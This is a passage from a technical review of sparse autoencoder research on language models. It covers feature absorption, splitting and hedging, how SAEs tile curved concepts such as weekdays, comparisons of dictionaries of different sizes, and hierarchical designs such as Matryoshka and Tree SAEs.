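A small step towards absorption shows why. Suppose the directions of the "dog" and "animal" latents have cosine similarity c, and consider a text on which the dog latent has the value 1. Moving a small amount ε of the animal direction into the dog latent lowers the animal latent's value by ε. It also lengthens the dog latent's direction by about cε, so rescaling that direction to length one raises the dog latent's value by about cε. The sum of the two values therefore falls by about (1 − c)ε, which is zero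 only if c is 1.

Dorrell's general condition concerns the values of the other latents while one latent is inactive. For two perpendicular latents, it requires that, while either one is inactive, the other is sometimes at or above its average over all inputs and sometimes at or below it. If the directions have cosine similarity c, the threshold is (1 − c) times that average. Independent features meet the condition easily, because one being inactive does not restrict the other's value. A "dog" latent paired with "animal" fails, because it is always zero while "animal" is inactive, and zero is high enough only if c is 1.

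For a whole dictionary, the condition applies to all the other latents at once. Each input on which a given latent is inactive defines a point with one coordinate per latent. Each coordinate is that latent's value on the input divided by its average value, minus one. The negatives of the given latent's cosine similarities with the dictionary's latents must form a point inside the convex hull of these points, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

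Splitting and absorption both replace an unstable pair of latents with latents that can be stable. Splitting replaces "animal" with "dog", "cat" and so on, each of which includes the animal direction as well as its own. Absorption keeps an "animal" latent but restricts it to animals that have no latent of their own. In both cases the latents become mutually exclusive, so each can reach its full value while another is inactive. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

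Dorrell trained dictionaries with two latents on artificial data and found that they mixed the underlying features only where the condition predicted it. A larger check used an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small with ordinary web text. It found no violations among about 14 million ordered pairs, formed from 3,700 sufficiently active latents. The pairwise condition is lenient, since a pair can pass if the more specific latent reaches the required level without the general one on a single text. Violations did appear when Dorrell applied the same SAE to code, to French and German Wikipedia, or to other layers of the model. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words was active every time a latent for words like "as" was.

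The training objective of an L1 SAE pushes nested latents, such as "animal" and "dog", out of the dictionary whether or not the language model represents nested concepts. The absence of such pairs from a trained SAE is therefore not evidence that the model lacks nested concepts.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

The features discussed so far each have their own direction, but GPT-2 Small represents the days of the week as a circle in a plane. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues also found circles for months and years in that model, and for days and months in the larger model Mistral 7B. They found that in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, transplanting only the part of the activation in the circle's plane had most of the effect of transplanting the whole layer. However, a model that has a circle for a concept may still use the concept poorly. GPT-2 Small has clean circles but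 answered only 8 of 49 questions about weekdays correctly.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives the names capture and tiling to the two ways an SAE can represent a curve like this. A manifold here is a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the whole shape, and their values together give the position on it. In tiling, each latent covers one region of the shape.

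The sparsity penalty favours tiling a circle with many latents. Suppose the circle has radius one and the SAE has three latents pointing 120 degrees apart, as in the time-of-day example. Reconstructing a point on the circle midway between two of them requires a value of 1 on each, for a penalty of 2λ. A latent pointing straight at that point would reduce the penalty to λ. An SAE with seven spare latents can therefore lower its penalty by giving each weekday its own latent.

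With fewer latents, the SAE has to draw boundaries. Suppose that the seven days lie at equal distances around the circle, that text mentions them equally often, and that the SAE has four latents for them and can use one at a time. The best it can do is to pair up six of the days and leave one alone. Two such tilings are:

| | Tiling A | Tiling B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | Monday, Tuesday | Tuesday, Wednesday |
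| Latent 2 | Wednesday, Thursday | Thursday, Friday |
| Latent 3 | Friday, Saturday | Saturday, Sunday |
| Latent 4 | Sunday | Monday |

Each shared latent points midway between its two days, about 26 degrees from each, which gives a squared error of 0.19 on both. The lone day has no error, so the average is 0.16 for either tiling. All seven tilings of this kind, one for each choice of the lone day, have the same loss. Yet an investigator would find a "weekend" latent in tiling B and none in tiling A, even though the model is the same in both cases and represents the day's position on the circle. If text mentioned some days more often than others, one tiling might have a slightly lower loss, but that would reflect word frequencies rather than any special status of weekends. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such ties could explain why SAEs trained from different starting points learn different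 features.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested which of the two forms SAEs adopt on artificial activations, which they built by adding together points from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on these data. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when k was about 4. With a lower k, they broke the shapes into pieces. With a higher k, many redundant latents were active at each point and no small group of latents accounted for the shape, which the researchers call dilution.

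SAEs trained on the open model Llama 3.1 8B also showed dilution. Across five SAE designs, reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies. When representing calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that responded to the final digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. For weekdays, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while L1 SAEs divided it along straight lines.

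Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem on when capture is possible. Shi and colleagues note that it assumes a compact group of latents, which the experiments did not find, and an idealised encoder rather than the trained one, so the evidence for tiling is mainly experimental. Tiling means that a latent's label may be accurate and still describe an arbitrary segment of something continuous.

### Dictionaries that are too small or too sparse

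Composition and absorption become easier as a dictionary grows, but having too few latents also causes distortions. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on activations built from two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent represented one and ignored the other, as it ideally should. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the latent's direction tilted towards the second, and its cosine similarity to the second was about a quarter of its similarity to the first. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent acquired a negative component of the second.

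Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. In another of their examples, the first feature appears alone on 30% of inputs and together with the second on 10%, always at strength 1. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second whenever it is present, so its average squared error is 0.1. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards the second feature adds a small error on the inputs with only the first feature, but makes the error much smaller on the inputs with both, and the average falls to 0.07. A stronger L1 penalty does not remove the advantage of tilting, because the second feature never makes the latent active on additional inputs. A strong enough penalty did prevent hedging when the two features were weakly positively correlated, so that the second sometimes occurred without the first, but it made no difference when the features tended not to occur together.

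Hedging makes it harder to avoid absorption by choosing a smaller dictionary. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and worsens as the SAE grows, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error and worsens as the SAE shrinks. To look for hedging in SAEs trained on the open language model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to each SAE and continued training. They measured how far the existing latents had shifted along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. They found hedging at every SAE size they tried, up to 65,536 latents, although it was much weaker in the larger SAEs.

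Even an SAE with the right number of latents can learn the wrong dictionary if too few of them are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built activations from five perpendicular features, of which two were present on average. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an average of 1.8 active latents. Training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlations were negative, the components were negative too.

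A larger experiment used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others mixed several features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features. The mixing happened because it again lowered the loss. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

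This is a problem for the usual way of comparing SAEs, which favors the one with the lower error at a given sparsity. By that standard, the correct dictionary would rank below an incorrect one whenever L0 was too low. Raising L0 later did not fully correct the features. SAEs that began with an L0 of 2 and went up to 11 kept many incorrect features, while those that began at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct ones.

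Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model, but it may be possible to estimate it from how similar the latents' decoder directions are. These directions become more similar when latents mix the same features. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine similarity between them was lowest at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied a related measure to Gemma 2 2B and found that the L0 it indicated was also the one at which latents best detected labelled concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

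### Whether splitting ends

Larger dictionaries can keep dividing latents, and two theoretical accounts describe where this leads. Dorrell finds that, under the L1 objective and with no limit on dictionary size, splitting continues until there is one latent for each ray of data. Suppose two latents are active on some input. A new latent pointing at that activation could reproduce it with a single value smaller than the sum of the original two, just as a "blue square" latent incurs a smaller L1 penalty than "blue" and "square" together. This holds for every input with more than one active latent, so giving each ray its own latent achieves the lowest possible loss.

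Several activations can share a latent if they lie on one ray, which is a half-line starting from the decoder's offset. Activations within λ/2 of that starting point need no latent. Splitting therefore stops early when the data lie on few rays. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on artificial points arranged in a cross, and it used only four, one for each arm. Activations from real text vary so much that few are likely to lie on exactly the same ray, so the limit would be close to one latent per activation. For an SAE trained on eight billion tokens, that could be billions of latents. Dorrell's result describes the limit toward which the loss pushes a growing dictionary, and no practical SAE comes near it.

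Peng and colleagues, whose theorems concern the recovery of a finite set of atoms, argue that splitting is a middle stage. In their account, the latents of an undersized dictionary are often molecules, which blend several atoms, and these separate as the dictionary grows. One of their examples is a family of three atoms: pet, dog and cat. To put numbers on it, suppose that the three are perpendicular, that every text in the family contains pet and either dog or cat, all at strength 1, and that dogs and cats are equally common. The best choice depends on how many latents the SAE can spare for the family:

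- With one latent, it points along pet + 0.5 × dog + 0.5 × cat. It is active on every text about pets and leaves a squared error of 0.5.
- With two, they point along pet + dog and pet + cat. Each text uses one of them and no latent covers all pets, so the general feature has split.
- With three, the SAE can have separate latents for pet, dog and cat. Each text uses two, and the general feature returns.

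The third latent becomes useful when the proportions of pet and dog vary. If the strengths were fixed, two latents would already reproduce every text exactly. For a text with pet at 1 and dog at 0.4, the pet + dog latent can at best produce 0.7 of each, which leaves a squared error of 0.18. Separate latents for pet and dog can reproduce any mixture of the two.

The two accounts give different results for the same text. Under the L1 penalty, separate latents incur a penalty of 1.4λ, while a single latent pointing in the direction of this mixture incurs 1.08λ. An L1 SAE with spare latents can therefore lower its loss by adding one for this mixture, then one for another, and so on towards Dorrell's limit. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active latents and put no penalty on their values. If k allows both the pet and dog latents to be active, adding a latent for the mixture has no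 benefit. If k allows only one, the SAE again benefits from a separate latent for each mixture, so their conclusion depends on choosing k correctly.

Absorption is also less advantageous under Peng and colleagues' assumptions. It requires the general latent's value to fall by the amount that the specific latent has taken over. They allow dog to be stronger than pet on some texts, where full absorption would require a negative value for the pet latent. An SAE cannot produce negative values, so the result would be a reconstruction error. In an L1 SAE, a lower penalty might outweigh that error, but there would be no offsetting benefit in an SAE with a fixed k that already has room for both latents.

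The two theories also consider different dictionaries. The isometry bound in Peng and colleagues' theorems excludes any dictionary that contains "pet", "dog" and an exact blend of the two. Dorrell's objective favours dictionaries of this kind. Dorrell has no such restriction and assumes nothing about how the activations arose, so the result about rays would hold even if a model's activations were built from a finite set of atoms. The two sets of theorems do not contradict each other. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle also does not extend to dictionaries with more latents than atoms, where the surplus latents could split atoms again.

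In SAEs of practical size, splitting depends heavily on k, the limit on active latents. Peng and colleagues found that a feature for words beginning with "a" faded in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones, but that the dip disappeared when they raised k in the smaller SAEs. This suggests that the limit caused much of the splitting. They also infer from the theory that the sparsity penalty was too strong in large SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, because related latents in those SAEs, such as those for places in San Francisco, have similar directions. Testing this inference would require training comparable SAEs with a weaker penalty.

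Continuous concepts are harder for the atomic account to explain. If the basic unit is a position on a circle, as in the time-of-day example, a larger SAE can always tile the circle more finely. Peng and colleagues reply that correlations between the activations of ordinary atoms can produce curved shapes, and that small sets of latents recover the manifolds for dates and colours in their SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite a construction by Prieto and colleagues in which compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features produces a circle much like those in language models. Finding a circle in a model's activations is therefore not enough to determine whether a finite list of atoms produces it.

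## Comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary can represent something a smaller one missed, or it can divide the same information differently. To find out how much of each happens in real models, researchers train SAEs of several sizes on the same model's activations and compare their latents.

### Early observations

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, which split into three in the SAE with 4,096 latents. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

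The researchers checked these splits against each latent's effect on the model's next-token predictions, which the SAE's training never used. The latents for letters and for digits in base64 promote largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent promotes digits much less. This is consistent with the model's tokenizer, which groups neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token rarely follows another. Similarly, in the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower latent in a larger dictionary, for "the" in writing about machine learning, promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

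The narrow latents therefore reflect distinctions that affect the model's predictions, but this doesn't show that the model represents each one as a separate unit. A model that represented "base64" and "digit" separately would also predict different tokens after a digit in base64 text, and a large SAE could combine the two properties into one latent.

As the dictionary grows, latents can merge as well as split. Bricken and colleagues traced the latents for technical writing across three dictionary sizes and found both, so the links between the latents did not form a tree of categories and subcategories. Some splits are also hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe a property in GPT-2 Small that has only two possible values, the position of a name in a certain type of sentence, but is split among at least ten latents. Each of these latents is active on a small set of prompts with no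 obvious theme.

If Bricken and colleagues are right that a large enough dictionary would find the "true features", the choice of size matters less than it seems, because a small dictionary is still a useful summary of them.

Templeton and colleagues found examples of both division and addition in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Peng and colleagues quote their description of an SAE with 34 million latents, in which the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was near latents for Alcatraz, the Presidio and other places in San Francisco. A smaller SAE had a broader San Francisco latent instead. Templeton and colleagues also found latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent, which looks more like new information.

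### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, introduced a method called stitching to tell these cases apart. The researchers trained eight SAEs on activations from one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents. All eight used the same 300 million tokens and sparsity penalty. They also compared two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

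An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so stitching can add a latent from one SAE to another. Suppose an activation is 2 × France + 3 × question, where the directions are perpendicular, and a small SAE has a latent for France but none for questions. Its squared error is 9. Adding a question latent from a larger SAE removes the error, but adding the larger SAE's France latent counts France twice and raises the error to 13.

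Leask and colleagues use the term "novel latents" for those that supply information missing from the smaller SAE, and "reconstruction latents" for those that overlap with it. Testing every combination would take too much computing, so they sorted latents by direction. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2, or below 0.4 for Gemma. They chose these thresholds because latents below them tended to reduce the error, while more similar latents tended to increase it.

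By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, or 43%, were novel relative to the smallest. Adding the novel latents to the smallest SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, about half the gap between the two SAEs' errors. SAEs of the same size matched on 94% of their latents, so most of the novel latents came from the change in size.

One novel latent in the larger SAE was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 13% higher. The same pattern held on average across all 657 novel latents, so the smaller SAE was evidently missing some information.

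The 43% share is less certain. A latent that combines three equally strong, perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so the sorting rule would classify it as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three. Leask and colleagues' error measurements make it unlikely that most novel latents are like this, but they show a tendency, with exceptions.

The dictionary did not appear complete at any size. The mean squared error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, and the last doubling still reduced it by about 6%. Some of that late improvement could come from dividing known concepts more finely.

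Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE, because adding them would count the same information twice. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two SAEs when their similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. They converted the smallest SAE into the next size by adding the novel latents and then making these swaps, and repeated the process up to 12,288 latents.

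The swaps usually reduced the number of active latents per input, as expected if the larger SAE describes the same information more sparsely. Their effect on reconstruction error is less clear. According to the main text, swaps improved reconstruction on average, but according to an appendix, they generally increased the error. Both could be true if a few swaps reduced the error a lot. If most swaps increase the error, most reconstruction latents make the description sparser but the reconstruction less accurate.

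Some of the connected groups were ordinary splits, with one latent in the smaller SAE linked to two more specific ones in the larger. In others, one latent in the larger SAE was similar to several in the smaller. Leask and colleagues suspected that the larger SAE's latent in these cases was a composition, like the "blue square" latent described earlier.

### Breaking latents into parts

To test this suspicion, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

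Many of the results are easy to interpret. The decoder direction of a latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposes into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R. The parts of a latent for the Android operating system include mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

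Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions of 1,000 latents using GPT-4o-mini. For each latent, they gave the model the explanations of its active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own explanation out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the four wrong options belonged to randomly chosen latents, so a general idea of the topic would often have been enough, as when "sports" is used to choose rugby over four unrelated subjects.

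The meta-latents' directions were similar to those of latents in an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed its data almost as well as before. Many latents in the large dictionary thus appear to be partly made of directions that a small dictionary contains.

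This is good evidence that those latents are not atomic, at least as directions, but weaker evidence that the language model composes "Einstein" from the same parts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that related latents may instead have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output. Latents for Einstein and for other physicists all make words about physics more likely, so their directions would share a component even if the model treated each person as a separate unit. A meta-SAE would find that component in either case. Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by, for example, removing only the "Germany" component from the model's activations and checking whether this changed its answers about Einstein's nationality but not those about his work.

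The meta-SAE also explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. These directions have length one, so if their average is close to zero, a typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with its reconstruction. This is just above the 0.7 that Leask and colleagues require for two latents to count as similar.

The other 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, such as Max Planck. The meta-SAE has only 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 directions, too few to give each person a separate one. If every latent consisted of some shared directions and one of its own, the meta-SAE would find the shared ones and leave the unique one unexplained. "Einstein" could then be an atom that the SAE has mixed with "scientist" and "Germany". The remainder might also contain noise from training, or more shared components that a larger meta-SAE would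 find. The meta-latents also come from one choice of size and sparsity, so there's no reason to assume that they are atomic.

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. They were unsure whether such a set exists. Their evidence came from two fairly small language models, and they did not test very large SAEs.

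### Features that persist in larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues tested the recovery principle's prediction that many features in a small SAE reappear in every larger one. They used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which convert a whole text into a single vector, usually so that a computer can compare texts by meaning. They used 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents.

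They matched latents one to one between dictionaries, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, 72.6% were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model. Latents for more common features were more likely to persist. When they instead matched latents by which inputs activated them, and how strongly, 59.7% were persistent for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

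Larger SAEs also had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, along with a longer tail of narrow ones. In k-means clustering, which assigns each text to exactly one group, the groups could only shrink as their number grew.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common to both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia-based datasets and another from non-Wikipedia datasets. Between any two collections, 26% to 59% of latents matched. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of the principal components matched, and the median was 1%.

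The comparison suggests that similar training texts don't fully explain the overlap between SAEs. However, PCA is a weak baseline, because when data vary about equally along two components, a slight change in the data can rotate both and break the match. Even in the best case for the SAEs, 41% of latents had no counterpart when the training texts changed.

Peng and colleagues also compared their largest SAEs for the two embedding models, which have different activation spaces, by correlating when latents were active. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents matched at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and 27,000 at 0.5. Some of the shared features were very specific, such as trigonometric half-angle identities and species of milkvetch. Such matches are hard to attribute to chance, although the two models may have learned these features from similar texts.

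### The letter "a"

Peng and colleagues tested whether general features lost to splitting return in larger dictionaries. They used three hierarchies with known labels: places, biological species and the opening letters of words. For each category, they found the latent that best detected it and measured that latent's accuracy on new examples. On average, both broad and narrow categories were easiest to detect in the two largest SAEs.

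The feature for words beginning with "a" was the clearest case of a feature disappearing and returning. The table shows the share of words with each of four openings on which the general "a" latent was active in the Gemini SAEs.

| Dictionary size | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

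At 2,048 latents, the SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general latent was inactive on most of those words. At 131,072 latents, it had both the general latent and the specific ones.

This example shows a weakness in comparing dictionaries by direction. Peng and colleagues expressed the directions in smaller SAEs as mixtures of those in the largest. At both 512 and 2,048 latents, the general latent consisted mainly of the largest SAE's "a" direction, with a weight of about 0.9. Comparing directions would therefore treat it as the same latent at all three sizes, although at 2,048 it missed most of the words it should have covered. Some of the 70% of latents whose directions persist may have similar gaps.

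The example also does not isolate the effect of size, because k rose along with the number of latents, as the table shows. The dip disappears when the smaller SAEs have the same k as the largest, so the return of the "a" latent may be due more to the higher k than to the larger dictionary. The same doubt applies to the average improvement on the three hierarchies, because only the two largest SAEs in the main experiment had a k of 128. The results on persistence are more reliable, since they held when k was 128 at every size.

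Larger dictionaries can also separate unrelated subjects that a smaller one combines in a single latent. One latent in the 4,096-entry Gemini SAE was active on texts about mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had different latents for these subjects. This kind of splitting is an improvement by almost any standard, but it does not show that the separate latents are atoms. Peng and colleagues use the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms when they analyse smaller ones, so their analysis cannot show whether a still larger SAE would divide those latents again.

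### How far the two studies conflict

The main results of the two studies seem contradictory because they measure different things. Leask and colleagues measure how many of the larger dictionary's latents are missing from the smaller one, while Peng and colleagues measure how many of the smaller dictionary's latents survive in the larger one. Most of a small dictionary can persist even when nearly all of the large one is different. For example, if 72.6% of 4,096 latents have counterparts in a dictionary of 131,072, that accounts for about 2,970 latents, or 2.3% of the larger dictionary.

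Because the threshold is 0.7 in both cases, the same pair of latents can also support both conclusions. If "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular, a latent that points equally along both has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Suppose the small SAE has the "animal" latent and the larger one has the combined latent. Peng and colleagues could count "animal" as persistent, and Leask and colleagues would count the combined latent as a reconstruction latent, perhaps one composed of several others.

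Both studies agree that small dictionaries are incomplete, as the recovery principle predicts. Peng and colleagues expect blended latents to separate into stable atoms if the dictionary is large enough and k is suitable. Leask and colleagues instead expect larger dictionaries to keep producing compositions, and recommend looking for other ways to find canonical units.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups set sparsity. Leask and colleagues kept the same sparsity penalty while increasing the dictionary size 128-fold, and the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. By Peng and colleagues' account, that could have been too few, which would have encouraged composition. A comparison of two Gemini SAEs fits this explanation. In the SAE with 32,768 latents and k at 64, the latents that best detected different openings of words beginning with "a" had a median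 cosine similarity of 0.144 with each other. With 131,072 latents and k at 128, the median was 0.008, leaving little shared component for a meta-SAE to find, although size and k changed together in this comparison too.

The difference in models is a bigger obstacle to comparing the studies. Leask and colleagues used a language model's activations for each token. Peng and colleagues used only embeddings of whole texts, and they describe testing language models' internal activations as a natural next step. Embedding models are typically trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, which may favour stable topic features. An experiment that varied dictionary size and sparsity separately on one language model's activations would be more informative than either study alone.

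A result averaged over many latents can be stable even when the individual entries in the dictionary change. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared how changes in a text's script, wording, language and meaning affect the latents active in Gemma 3 27B. Changing the script had the largest effect and changing the meaning had the smallest, and this pattern was nearly identical for SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. An investigator looking for one hidden fact, however, depends on the individual entries, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the entries for rare features are the least likely to persist.

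### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

Some researchers try to avoid the choice of size by training one dictionary that contains both broad and narrow features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. It places several dictionaries inside one another. If the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, for example, the first 1,000 latents must reconstruct each activation on their own, the first 4,000 must do so as well, and then all 16,000. The training loss adds up the errors:

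L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the i-th nested dictionary. The SAE also limits the number of active latents, and the full loss has a small extra term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

The animal and dog example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains an "animal" latent and only a larger one contains "dog". A dog text has the activation animal + dog, so the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the animal latent is active. If absorption has left the animal latent inactive on dog texts, the error is 2. Absorption still makes the full dictionary sparser, but it now increases the error of the smallest one.

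Bussmann and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from a known tree of features, in which specific features occurred only with their general ones. A standard SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree with only slight mixing between features.

They also traced absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which activated on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. Anyone relying on the larger dictionary could have missed that the model treats Lily as a female name. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and less overlap between latents than standard ones, but slightly worse reconstruction.

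However, the innermost dictionary in the nested design is prone to hedging, as other small dictionaries are, because it is deliberately too small to represent all the features. For example, its "animal" latent may be active on the right texts but have a direction skewed towards "dog".

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes each narrow latent the child of a parent latent. A child can be active only when its parent is. The training procedure periodically gives new parents to children that are never active.

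Cao and colleagues also show that it is easy to find false hierarchies. Researchers often treat one latent as the parent of another if it is active almost every time the other is. One latent in the study had no apparent meaning but was active on 20% of tokens, so by this rule it was the parent of most latents they could interpret. Another was active mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on political words, so it appeared to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat". Peng and colleagues report 114,762 parent-child pairs, which they extracted from correlations between activations in their largest Gemini SAE. Some are convincing, such as the chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane, but Cao and colleagues' examples are a reason to check such pairs for shared meaning before accepting them.

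Cao and colleagues propose an additional test. They train a probe to detect the child's concept and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five most similar to the probe's direction. In SAEs with about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 Small, the Tree SAE produced substantially more parent-child pairs that passed than the other designs. It had about as little splitting and absorption as a Matryoshka SAE and reconstructed activations better. But many of its latents were never active, and some of its pairs still failed the test.

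The design from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over. It had the best reconstruction of all the designs tested but more splitting and absorption than a standard TopK SAE, so reconstruction error is evidently a poor guide to whether a dictionary has kept its general features.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces splitting without nested dictionaries or assigned parents. It adds a penalty computed jointly over a batch of inputs. The method pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar. The penalty for the pair is the sum of the lengths of their activation vectors across the batch, multiplied by the squared cosine similarity of their decoder directions.

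Consider a batch with one dog text and three texts about other animals. The table compares separate "animal" and "dog" latents with full absorption.

| | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" values | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| "Dog" values | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.41, 0, 0, 0 |
| Sum of all values (L1) | 5 | 4.41 |
| Sum of the two lengths | 3 | 3.15 |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.71 |
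| C2R penalty for the pair | 0 | 1.57 |

The usual L1 penalty favours absorption, while the new one favours separate latents. But the sum of the lengths is not always smaller for separate latents. If the batch contained three dog texts and one other, the sum would be 3.73 for separate latents and 3.45 for full absorption. Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty on lengths discourages absorption under a condition on the relative strength of the two features, and they find that the condition held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they examined.

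On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, the C2R penalty reduced splitting and absorption without making reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs reduced both further but reconstructed less accurately. The C2R penalty also pushes similar directions apart, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features that have related directions.

All these designs make it harder to tell whether a hierarchy comes from the language model or from the SAE. A Tree SAE's design forces the parent to be active whenever the child is, so this pattern is not evidence about the model. The probe test is more informative, but the training loss also pushes parents and children towards passing it. In a Matryoshka SAE, the researchers choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and the smallest one holds the features that most reduce the reconstruction error. These tend to be common features, which need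 not be the general categories that the model uses. The artificial data show that a Matryoshka SAE can recover a hierarchy that exists. A useful control would be to train one on data without any hierarchy and see which features end up in the smallest dictionary.

The absence of a general latent from a standard SAE is just as ambiguous, given Dorrell's result on nested latents. A general feature would be better evidence for a hierarchy if it appeared under several SAE designs and if altering it changed the model's behavior on all of its special cases. Matryoshka training alone does not ensure even the first condition. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it does not guarantee that the same features recur across training runs or levels of sparsity.

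## Comparisons between training runs that differ only in their random seed

The seed is a number that determines the random weights an SAE starts training with. Changing only the seed is a stricter test of uniqueness than changing the dictionary size, because the two SAEs then have the same number of latents and the same sparsity setting, and are trained on the same language model and the same texts in the same order. If the model has one correct list of features and training finds it, the two SAEs should contain the same latents.

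### How to match latents

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run need not correspond to latent 500 in another. Researchers have to pair latents across runs before they can compare them.

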